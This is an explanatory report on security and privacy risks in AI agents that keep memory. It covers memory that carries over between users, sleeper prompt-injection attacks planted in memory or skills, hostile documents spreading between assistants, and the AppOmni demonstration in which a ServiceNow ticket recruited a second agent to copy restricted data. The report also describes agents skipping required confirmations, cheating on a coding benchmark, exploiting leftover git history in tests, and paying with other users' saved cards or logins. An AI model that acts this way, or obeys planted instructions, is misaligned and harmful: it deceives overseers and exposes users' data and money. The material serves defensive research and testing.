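Yang and colleagues' experiments all used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on six recent models, with one user instead of several. During minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note about this, and the researchers loaded it into a new session with a much more serious task, such as changing a payment run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs with the note, and in under 1% without memory.

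A model judge compared 599 of the notes with the user's original instruction and rated 93% as broader. Accurate notes would not solve the whole problem, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when they had the raw conversation. A note's breadth also didn't reliably predict unsafe behaviour, so a tester has to run the later task as well as read the memory.

More capable models are not always more resistant to misleading memory entries. After ten legitimate repairs of outdated software tests, Claude Opus 4.8's notes raised its rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed, from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to expose the problem, so these figures are not everyday rates.

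### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before it entered the shared state. They instructed it to keep the general task and its solution, remove anything that applied only to that user, and store nothing if it could not separate the two. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

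The Slack memory consists of conversation, so once the cleaner removes the sentence containing the rule, little remains for the agent to follow. The clinical memory also stores code, and the rule remains there after cleaning. One user wanted the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without a plus or minus sign. The cleaner deleted that request from the question but left the code, which subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user who asked for the change between the first and last readings got 26 instead of −1.

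This example also contains a programming error. The difference between the highest and lowest readings is generally not the size of the change from the first reading to the last, so the code may have been wrong for the first user too. Shared memory can spread mistakes as well as local rules, and a cleaner that looks only for user preferences will miss the mistakes.

A rounding rule often sits in a single function call, which a better cleaner could find and remove. A counting method may shape the whole query, which helps explain why procedural contamination fell so little. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent also copies more code on MIMIC-III because the queries there average 2.7 tables each and are harder to write from scratch.

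The cleaner's instructions listed rounding, month-only dates, "zero/nonzero" answers and telltale phrases such as "for billing" as things to remove, and the test entries contain all of these. Because the instructions matched the test entries so closely, the 6% on Slack may be optimistic, and the 41% that remained on MIMIC-III is more worrying.

It also matters when toxic content is removed. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had several agents hold a discussion in which the first agent was either hostile or constructive. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering. The summaries of hostile discussions all passed a toxicity filter, but the replies that followed them scored 0.14 higher on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 than replies in constructive discussions. Rewriting toxic summaries reduced this gap only to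 0.09, while cleaning the messages before the agents summarised them reduced it to less than 0.001.

### Keeping the benefits of shared memory

An agent could avoid all cross-user contamination by keeping a separate memory for each user, but then it couldn't use what it learned from one user to help another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that on web navigation tasks, sharing experience between users raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with giving each agent only its own user's experience. The benefit disappeared when users already had experience of nearly all the websites involved.

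Their system shares methods but keeps each user's preferences private. On average, it did better than a version that also showed agents other users' preferences, even though that version labelled whose preferences they were and told agents not to copy them. A strict audit confirmed that an agent had applied the wrong user's preferences in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where agents had seen other users' preferences. Separating methods from preferences is sensible, but some methods also contain one user's choices, such as the rule to count each patient once.

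Labels worked better for logins. When So and colleagues put the owner's name in each login note, use of the wrong account fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. With each model, the agents also completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks when the memory was correct, apparently more because of the sentence format than the names. Much of the misuse returned when the notes had the wrong owner's name, so the name has to come from a verified login, not the agent's guess. B's entry may need to record what the definition was for as well as B's name, because C might work on the same report and need the same definition.

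### From several users to several agents

Yang and colleagues tested one agent serving several people, so applying their result to a team of agents is an inference, though a reasonable one. If the clinic's scheduling agent stores B's definition and the billing agent retrieves it when serving C, the billing agent is in much the same position as the single agent. It may have even less context, since it wasn't part of the conversation with B. But agents with different jobs ask different questions and might retrieve each other's entries less often.

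In the discussion experiment by Wang, Goyal and colleagues, influence passed between agents through a shared summary, but the source of that influence was deliberately hostile. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for deciding what enters a memory that agents share. Rules based on agreement between sources, consistency with other entries or the authority of the source each let some falsehoods reach a later agent's answer. B's entry would be even harder to reject because it is true for B.

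### Testing an agent that remembers

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to start every trial from a clean environment. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) left by earlier trials. But a test for contamination has to start with something in memory. The tester can save one copy of the memory before B's session and another after it, then restore the right copy before each of C's runs.

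The tester should also record which entries the agent retrieved and what it wrote. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of how the order of construction affects agent memory, points out that comparing answers alone can't locate changes in the memory. A successful task also doesn't prove that the agent used the right entry. In 29 of So and colleagues' runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed the official check. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

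The order of users matters because C gets the right answer if C asks before B. A test that runs the users in one random order has a 50% chance of putting C first and missing the fault. Running the users in one order and then in reverse covers every pair both ways in two runs. This can still miss faults that need two earlier entries, or faults that depend on an entry a third user overwrites before the later user asks.

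Task order also affects performance scores. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), one agent's success rate ranged from 57.5% to 63.8% across four shuffled task orders, starting each time with an empty memory. Some of that spread may be chance. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) studies a system that predicts an agent's next steps. Without memory, task order changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on five of six benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the other. With memory, the difference reached 4.4 points.

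*The Past Is Prologue* (2026) found that order matters less when a controller accepts only some of the proposed changes to memory. According to *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), most earlier studies of web agents that learn from experience report one run in one fixed order. It repeats each experiment three times and adds two shuffled orders, which helps separate the effect of order from chance. The extra computation is one reason other studies don't do this. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) notes that each new order means running the whole sequence again, including every memory update.

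Finally, versions being compared need separate stores, and different task names or containers don't guarantee that separation. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined public setups for testing agents. In one, they passed information between two supposedly separate containers over a default network. In another, two attempts at the same task used the same scoring workspace, so one could overwrite the other's results. A clinic comparing an old and a new version of its agent should give each its own copy of the same starting memory. If they share one and the old version serves B first, the new version may tell C that there were two patients last year and look worse because of a note the old version wrote.

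## Planted memories that act in a later session

User B's note about "last year" misled user C by accident. An attacker can do the same deliberately by putting false information or an instruction where an agent will read it and save it. Suppose the clinic's records agent summarises a letter that falsely says an insurer has a new address for claims. The agent saves the address, and nothing harmful happens that day. Three weeks later, the billing agent uses the saved address and sends a patient's claim to a stranger. Neither the billing agent nor the user who asked for the claim saw the letter.

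Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a sleeper attack. The agent stores hostile content, the content persists after the task ends, and a later, harmless request brings it into use. Let U(t) be 1 if the attacker reaches the goal during task t, and 0 otherwise. An attack planted in task t and triggered k tasks later then satisfies

U(t) = 0 and U(t + k) = 1

A test that ends with task t records this as a failed attack.

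### The same agents with and without a delay

The sleeper benchmark has 474 base cases. Each runs once as a single request and three more times with a delay, for a total of 1,896 instances. In the delayed versions, the hostile content stays in the conversation history, a memory store or a skill (saved instructions for a type of task). This content is a dormant instruction, an instruction that first makes the agent ask the user for missing details, or a false fact such as a wrong account number. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over seven models.

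| Planted content | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The published averages for the three rows (26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6%) include the single-request column. Excluding that column, the average success rates for the delayed attacks are 32.9%, 32.1% and 56.1%.

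GPT-5.4 looked safe on single requests, where no type of attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time, but attacks that used false information in its skills succeeded in 63.3% of cases. Rankings can also reverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed dormant instructions less often than DeepSeek-R1 in single requests (6.2% versus 17.9%) but more often with skills (92.6% versus 57.4%).

Delay alone may not explain these gaps. In one online-shop example, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product in the single-request version. In the delayed version, the user later asked it to remove a discontinued product, and it used the product number the attacker had supplied. The later request gave the agent a legitimate reason to delete a product, so the delayed attack had a better opportunity as well as a delay. Similarly, an attack that needs details from the user can hardly succeed before the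 agent has them, so the 0.5% is weak evidence of resistance. Testers should still include the later request, because real users will make similar requests.

Ordinary task scores don't show how often these attacks succeed. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed similar shares of their users' tasks (65.2% and 66.0%), but the attacks succeeded in 55.6% of cases against Gemini and 11.2% against Qwen. These tests used simulated tools. Li and colleagues also ran attacks in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working files, databases and web requests. Those attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on both models they tried.

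### Recording each stage

A planted entry may do nothing at first and still work later. In tests with dormant instructions and a memory store, agents wrote to memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. The researchers then took the failed Qwen3.5-Plus runs in which the agent had stored something and made another request in a new session. This raised the attack's overall success rate among all Qwen3.5-Plus runs with a successful write from 41.0% to 85.6%. For skills, the rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 28.6%.

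A tester therefore needs to know how far each attack got. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 office tasks and inserted one hostile passage into one tool result. They record whether the passage enters memory, whether a later search retrieves it, and whether the agent then carries out the attacker's goal. They also separate persistence, where the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, where it retrieves a copy written in a later session, which would remain if someone deleted only the original.

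Their scores leave out the session in which the agent first reads the passage, so any harm counted must have come through memory. All five memory systems were vulnerable. One score is the share of runs with at least one harmful task, and another is the share of all later tasks that were harmful. If each of ten runs has 20 later tasks and one task in each run is harmful, the first score is 100% and the second is 5%.

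### Spread through shared documents

In these experiments, hostile content stays with one agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether such content can spread between assistants that belong to different people, keep private memories and never message each other. Alice's assistant reads a hostile report and makes a note of its contents. When Alice later asks for a handover document, her assistant includes the hostile content. Bob asks his own assistant to summarize the document, so it reads that content too. A tester who inspected only shared memory and messages between agents would miss this transfer.

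The researchers simulated 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 people, in settings such as healthcare, software work and family life. Every run began with clean memories and one hostile document. An assistant counted as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal. These goals ranged from promoting a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The first assistant infected is hop 1, an assistant infected by the first assistant's document is hop 2, and so on.

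| Model | Assistants infected | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

In larger simulations, with 30 people and three hostile documents, the content reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90% to 100% of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run, either directly or through later documents. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have stopped the spread, because the assistant could read the document again.

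The experimental conditions favored these attacks. The main experiments relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the hostile text in each new document. Without the service, and on a different model, 21% of assistants kept both the goal and the means of spreading it, compared with 32% to 73% in the main experiments. All assistants in a workflow ran on the same model, and the researchers tuned the hostile text to that model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. A real group whose members use different assistants would probably be harder to infect, and blocking uploads to unknown services would disable the main version of the attack.

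An infection by this definition isn't necessarily harmful, since a preference for a soft drink counts. But 96% to 100% of infected assistants also sent documents to the attacker's service, which is a leak regardless of the goal.

### Finding the cause and deciding when to stop

In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that a check on a single turn cannot cover both the planting of a memory and its later effect. In the billing agent's run, a real user makes the request, the agent uses the right tool, and the address comes from the clinic's own records. To show that the letter caused the error, a tester needs to compare runs with and without the planted entry, as in the test for B's note. If other agents have copied the address into documents, the run without the planted entry also needs clean versions of those documents.

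Identifying the responsible agent is also harder. The records agent accepted a letter as genuine, and the billing agent used the address on file. To connect the two, the clinic needs to know where each entry came from. The agent that causes visible harm may also not have spread the content. In the larger document simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions.

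When an attack is delayed, the tester has no obvious point at which to stop. Of 69 DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in the 36 workflows, 65 ended either with every assistant infected or too soon after the latest spread to tell whether it had stopped. In the larger simulations, some chains paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed.

Suppose a planted entry has a 2% chance of causing harm in each later session, independently of the others. The chance that a test with 20 later sessions shows no harm is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 149 sessions. Reporting "no harm in 20 later sessions" is therefore more accurate than calling the agent safe.

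### Summaries that hide the source

Most agents store a summary instead of the original text, and the summary often omits where the information came from. "A letter says the insurer has moved" becomes "The insurer's address is...", which looks like something the clinic has checked.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim. In one, the user makes the claim, and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. Seven models summarised the histories under seven sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, some unauthorised claims gained authority. The remaining combination stored no unauthorised claims.

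One bad summary in 350 was enough to count towards the 48 out of 49, so that figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. On average, the models stored 26.0% of the unauthorised claims and gave too much authority to 17.8%, which is about two thirds of those they stored. That share fell to about one in eight when the models were told to keep each marked claim with its source and any doubts about it. When models received a claim without its source, they took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases.

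Checking the finished summary for hostile wording may come too late, as Wang and colleagues found with toxic discussions. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to unauthorised actions in 93.3% of invented cases. A filter for prompt injections left the rate unchanged. A broader content filter cut it to 20%, but half of the legitimate actions then failed. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that once an earlier step has discarded a memory's source, the memory's wording cannot restore it.

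Widely used products also obscure where information came from. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, and every one appeared in the position of a user message. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that, even without an attacker, summaries can present an outdated remark or hearsay as settled fact.

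### Source labels and their cost

The obvious remedy is to label each memory with its source when the agent writes it. In an end-to-end test by Zhan and colleagues, automatic labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

A label has an effect only if the model or the software around it acts on it. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared labels that a model can see with labels that the surrounding software enforces. When the software enforces them, information from an outside document cannot trigger a payment or a data transfer until the user confirms it. Six models each worked through 60 simulated office sessions and encountered 150 planted items.

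| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels nearly solved the problem for four models, but *Manufactured Confidence* reported that models ignore a passive source tag, so a developer can't assume a new model will respect one. The remaining 5% for Llama came entirely from bad requests that the simulated user approved. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better against the models that rely on visible labels.

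Enforced labels also slow the use of legitimate outside information, such as notice that an insurer has moved. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a source label does not show whether a statement is true. With no attacker present, enforced labels reduced the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for all six models. Each outside fact required one exchange with the user, the first time an important action depended on it. There were 15 such facts and 105 relevant requests, which accounts for the remaining 14%. A clinic that relied on more outside facts would have to answer more questions.

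The three most cautious models did even worse when labels were visible but not enforced, completing only 70% to 75% of requests unprompted. When the memory system merged the user's answer with an older, untrusted entry, the merged entry became untrusted and the agent asked again. More than half of Gemini's questions were about something the user had already told it.

Other studies report almost no drawbacks from defences, but they measure different things. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports no successful attacks and no loss of legitimate work. Motwani notes that this system also asks the user to confirm uncorroborated outside facts once. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) found that four defences caused no detectable loss of accuracy and used at most 4.5% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). But the source check in that study never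 blocked anything, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of blocking.

Checks on incoming text and memory writes offer partial protection. The best check that Li and colleagues tried examined both, and it cut the success rate of sleeper attacks from 31.8% to 16.4%. In the document experiments, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

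Source records also help with repair. After Motwani withdrew the hostile documents, undefended agents still had 67% to 93% of the planted items they had saved, depending on the model. With labels, none remained. But deletion can remove too much. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that deletes everything derived from a deleted source. Forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when LinEra summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

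### Small leak rates over a sequence of tasks

Errors can also build up over time without an attacker. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested a single user's agent on 986 sequences of about six tasks involving mail, calendars and notes. New messages arrive between tasks, and each sensitive fact has a list of people who may know it. The agent passes a sequence only if it never reveals a sensitive fact to anyone who is not on that fact's list.

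The last column below shows the expected pass rate if leaks were independent, calculated as p^5.96, where p is the pass rate per task and 5.96 is the average number of tasks.

| Model | Tasks without a leak | Sequences without a leak | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 37.8% | 34% |
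| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 14.6% | 11% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% | 10% |

The two right-hand columns are close, so nearly all of the drop comes from having more chances to fail. The agents showed little sign of getting worse as they went on. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked in 9.6% to 12.4% of tasks at every position in the sequence. The design makes a steady rate more likely, because later tasks don't depend on the agent having done the earlier ones correctly. The same calculation would not work for a planted memory, because one bad entry can affect many later tasks.

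The researchers' defence is also called PrivacyFlow. Before acting, the agent plans what to share, considers what each recipient could infer from it, and goes ahead, refuses or asks the user. This reduced the number of tasks with leaks by 53% to 80% and raised the share of leak-free sequences to between 58.8% and 81.7%. A simple instruction to protect privacy changed the pass rate per task by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it worsened the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

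For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the planning took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as many tokens, while average task success fell only from 97.0% to 94.2%. DeepSeek V3.2's success fell much further, from 90.2% to 71.6%. GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89.4% of tasks. If approved requests count as acceptable, the share of its sequences with no violation and at least half of the work done rises from 69.9% to 98.2%. The simulated user approved most plans with little resistance, so this result is weak evidence about whether a busy receptionist would catch the bad ones.

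## ServiceNow's agents and borrowed permissions

A planted instruction can take effect without being stored in memory first if the agent that reads it can call on a more powerful agent. AppOmni, a security company, showed this in November 2025 with Now Assist, the AI part of ServiceNow, which organisations use to handle IT faults and other office requests. Every permission check worked as designed, but an ordinary user still got the contents of a ticket that the access rules did not allow them to read.

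### One ticket copied into another

Aaron Costello, who then led security research at AppOmni, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. The first summarises incident tickets so that staff can sort them. The second can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. Costello then created an ordinary user account that could write tickets but not read other people's. He used it to write a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.

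The administrator later used the first agent on this ticket. The agent couldn't carry out the instructions alone, so the system found the second agent, which copied text from a restricted ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make an attacker an administrator and to email data out.

Three default settings let the agents find each other. The language model has to support agent discovery, and both models available to customers supported it. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put all agents on the same virtual assistant into one team. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow did when a customer published it.

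The attack also needs tools that run without a person's approval. One system property makes all of an agent's tools run this way, and The Hacker News (2025) lists disabling it among the remedies. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists this property as off by default, but customers who never changed it could still have individual tools that need no approval.

By default, an agent runs with the permissions of the person who started the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the text it reads. The steps were therefore:

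| Step | Permissions used | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary user writes a ticket | Ordinary user's | This user may create tickets |
| The first agent reads it | Administrator's | The administrator may read it |
| The second agent joins the task | Team settings | Both agents are discoverable and on one team |
| The second agent reads the restricted ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may read it |
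| The second agent edits the ordinary user's ticket | Administrator's | The administrator may edit it |
| The ordinary user opens that ticket | Ordinary user's | It is this user's own ticket |

No check compares the fourth step with the fifth, even though together they move text from a ticket the ordinary user isn't allowed to read to one the user can read.

Each agent could also pass its own test. If a tester gave the first agent this ticket and no teammates, the agent might try to follow the instructions, but it could not change a record. A test of the second agent might have an administrator ask it to copy text between two tickets, which is its job. If the ordinary user asked for the restricted ticket directly, the access rules would block the request. The failure appears only when a test includes the ticket's author, the administrator and both agents.

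### What ServiceNow said and changed

ServiceNow told Costello the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings. Its position has some merit, since customers control the settings and the agents never exceeded the administrator's permissions. But AppOmni says customers often don't realise that their agents share a team, and customers can't choose sensibly about a setting they don't know exists.

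ServiceNow has since added other controls. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes role masking, a feature added in December 2025 that limits an agent to an approved part of the user's permissions. Customers have to configure it, and Chen does not link it to AppOmni's report. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, new installations also block users from accessing any agent without an explicit access rule, while older installations have to opt in. The new default would not have stopped the demonstration, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

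None of these accounts describes an attack on a real customer. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow said it had no evidence of attacks using another Now Assist vulnerability, which it patched in October 2025. That statement does not cover the agent-discovery settings.

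AppOmni also had a commercial interest, since it launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents on 19 November (AppOmni, 2025) and Costello's article promotes it. ServiceNow's reply supports the account of how the agents behave, so this interest matters more for claims about how many customers are at risk. AppOmni gives no figure for that or for how often the agents followed such instructions.

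AppOmni recommends human approval for powerful tools, separate teams of agents for separate tasks, and monitoring. Approval should work fairly well here, because an administrator who only wanted a ticket sorted would have reason to question a request to copy a different ticket. Separate teams would stop the first agent from recruiting the second, but would also block legitimate requests, such as asking it to record a category on the ticket.

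### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about this kind of failure long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file.

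Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy points out that the code for this output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission.

The compiler had authority from both the customer and the operators, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. As a result, it used one party's authority to carry out the other's request.

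| Hardy's compiler | AppOmni's demonstration |
|---|---|
| The customer who named the billing file | The ordinary user who wrote the ticket |
| The file name | The instructions in the ticket |
| The compiler | The two agents |
| The compiler's permission to write in its directory | The administrator's permissions |
| The overwritten billing file | The copied ticket |

In Hardy's case, the customer caused the damage by running a program that had more authority than the customer did. Limiting the program to the customer's permissions would have saved the billing file. AppOmni's case already had that safeguard, since the agents used only the requester's permissions. It did not help because the person running the agents was an administrator, who was the victim and whose own authority was the extra authority involved.

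This affects what counts as a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as a case where the agent is allowed to access something that the authenticated user who started the task is not. AppOmni's demonstration falls outside this definition, because the administrator could read both tickets. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that also covers an agent acting on untrusted text with a user's authority. The wider definition is more useful for testing, because a tester using the narrow one would stop after checking that the administrator had access to both tickets.

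### Three rules for delegated work

Let U be the set of the requesting user's permissions and A the set of the agent's. A system can let the agent use A, U, or U ∩ A, the permissions they share.

Suppose someone at the clinic asks the records agent to book a follow-up, and the agent has to read the doctor's note to find out how long the appointment should be. The agent may read every patient's notes but not the payroll. The receptionist may read neither, the administrator may read both, and all three may write to the calendar. The patient's file also contains a malicious letter with instructions to copy the payroll and another patient's diagnosis into the calendar entry. Assume the agent obeys any instruction it reads, so that only the permissions can limit what it copies.

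| Permissions the agent uses | The receptionist asks | The administrator asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own (A) | The booking succeeds, and the diagnosis gets out | The booking succeeds, and the diagnosis gets out |
| The requester's (U) | The booking fails, and nothing gets out | The booking succeeds, and both the diagnosis and the payroll get out |
| Only those held by both (U ∩ A) | The booking fails, and nothing gets out | The booking succeeds, and the diagnosis gets out |

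The first rule also lets the receptionist get a diagnosis by simply asking the agent, without a hostile letter. The second stops this but blocks a legitimate booking, and it makes the agent most dangerous when the user with the most access runs it. The third protects the payroll from the administrator's agent, but it blocks everything that either of the other two blocks, including the receptionist's booking. None of the rules protects the other patient's notes when the administrator makes the request, because both the administrator and the agent are allowed to read them.

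ServiceNow offers all three options. An agent can run as an "AI user" with its own fixed roles, or as a "dynamic user" with the requester's roles, which is the default. The third option is role masking, which limits the roles an agent can use. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that the system applies these limits first to the workflow, then to the agent, then to the tool. If a user has roles {a, b, c}, the workflow allows {a, b} and the agent allows {b, d}, the agent runs with {b}.

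Running an agent as an AI user breaks this sequence. If the agent in the example runs as an AI user with roles {b, d, e}, it gets all three, including two that the requester never had. If the workflow itself runs as an AI user, the agents it calls inherit from that identity, and the requester's roles no longer limit them. This is similar to the problem with Hardy's compiler, which used its own permissions to write to a file that its user couldn't.

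Customers have a practical reason to run workflows as an AI user with elevated roles. In ServiceNow, a run fails if the requester lacks access to any component assigned to the workflow, even one that the run doesn't need. ServiceNow says that such an AI user lets the run succeed for a requester with lower privileges. An administrator who gets many complaints about failed requests may well choose this setup.

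Role masking could have limited the damage in AppOmni's tests, for example by withholding the role an agent needs to create administrators. It would be less effective against the copied ticket, because the second agent's job is to read and edit tickets and its approved roles would normally allow both. The mask would help if the second agent inherited a read-only limit from the first, so customers should test whether that limit carries over when one agent recruits another.

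### Passing on less authority

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for an output file. Typing the billing file's name would have had no effect, because a name doesn't grant permission.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this to language-model agents. A trusted program turns the user's request into a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and the number of times agents may delegate. An agent can pass on all or part of the grant but can't add to it. A narrow enough grant would have let the administrator's agents read and categorise one ticket and do nothing else.

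The hard part is deciding how narrow the grant should be. Before the agents start work, the program has to determine whether a request needs one record, as in "Sort this ticket", or many, as in "find similar faults and link them".

The receptionist needs information derived from a note she isn't allowed to read, so narrower permissions don't solve her problem. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents adapt their answers to the requester. In its example, a senior manager who asks for a summary of a financial report gets the figures, while a junior analyst gets an overview without them. Similarly, an agent could tell the receptionist that the appointment needs forty minutes without revealing the diagnosis. No experiment supports the proposal, which relies on a separate reasoning program to judge what each person may be told.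 A fixed form would be safer for predictable requests such as the length of an appointment.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), another proposal, requires a cryptographic record that traces each step an agent takes to permission granted by a person. That would help investigators, but it would not have prevented the copying, because both agents' authority traced back to the administrator, who had asked them to work on the ticket.

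### Using the wrong person's login

In ServiceNow, the platform determines whose permissions apply. But an agent that finds passwords in its memory may choose for itself whose permissions to use, and the service it logs in to would normally accept any valid password. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So et al.) tests how the wording of a stored login affects this choice.

The tests used simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. The researchers separate three events: another person's login reaches the agent, the agent uses it, and that person's account changes. In their setup, each event depends on the one before, so

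P(change) = P(exposure) × P(use | exposure) × P(change | use)

When logins came from the shared memory, agents were often exposed to other people's logins but rarely used them. To study use on its own, the researchers removed the requester's login for one app and put another person's valid login in its place. Seven models did the same 35 tasks with each of five wordings of the login information. The first three wordings were plain records under a heading that said the logins came from "my previous sessions" and were ready to use. The second added the owner's name at the end of each record, and the third also warned that some sessions had been for other people. The fourth described an earlier session in sentences, and the fifth also named the person that session was for. The table shows how many of the 35 runs had the agent acting in the wrong person's account.

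| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at end | The same, with a warning | Sentence, no owner | Sentence with owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

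Without stored logins, no model used the wrong account. The first column overstates everyday risk, because the heading read almost like an instruction to use the login, and the requester's own login was missing. When the researchers restored the requester's login alongside the other person's, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Sonnet.

The position of the owner's name seems to matter a great deal. When the name came at the start of the record instead of the end, misuse fell from 23 runs to 4 for DeepSeek and from 28 to 3 for Sonnet, though the punctuation changed too. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins worked less well. Misuse still occurred in 13 runs for DeepSeek, 18 for GPT-5.4 and 25 for Sonnet.

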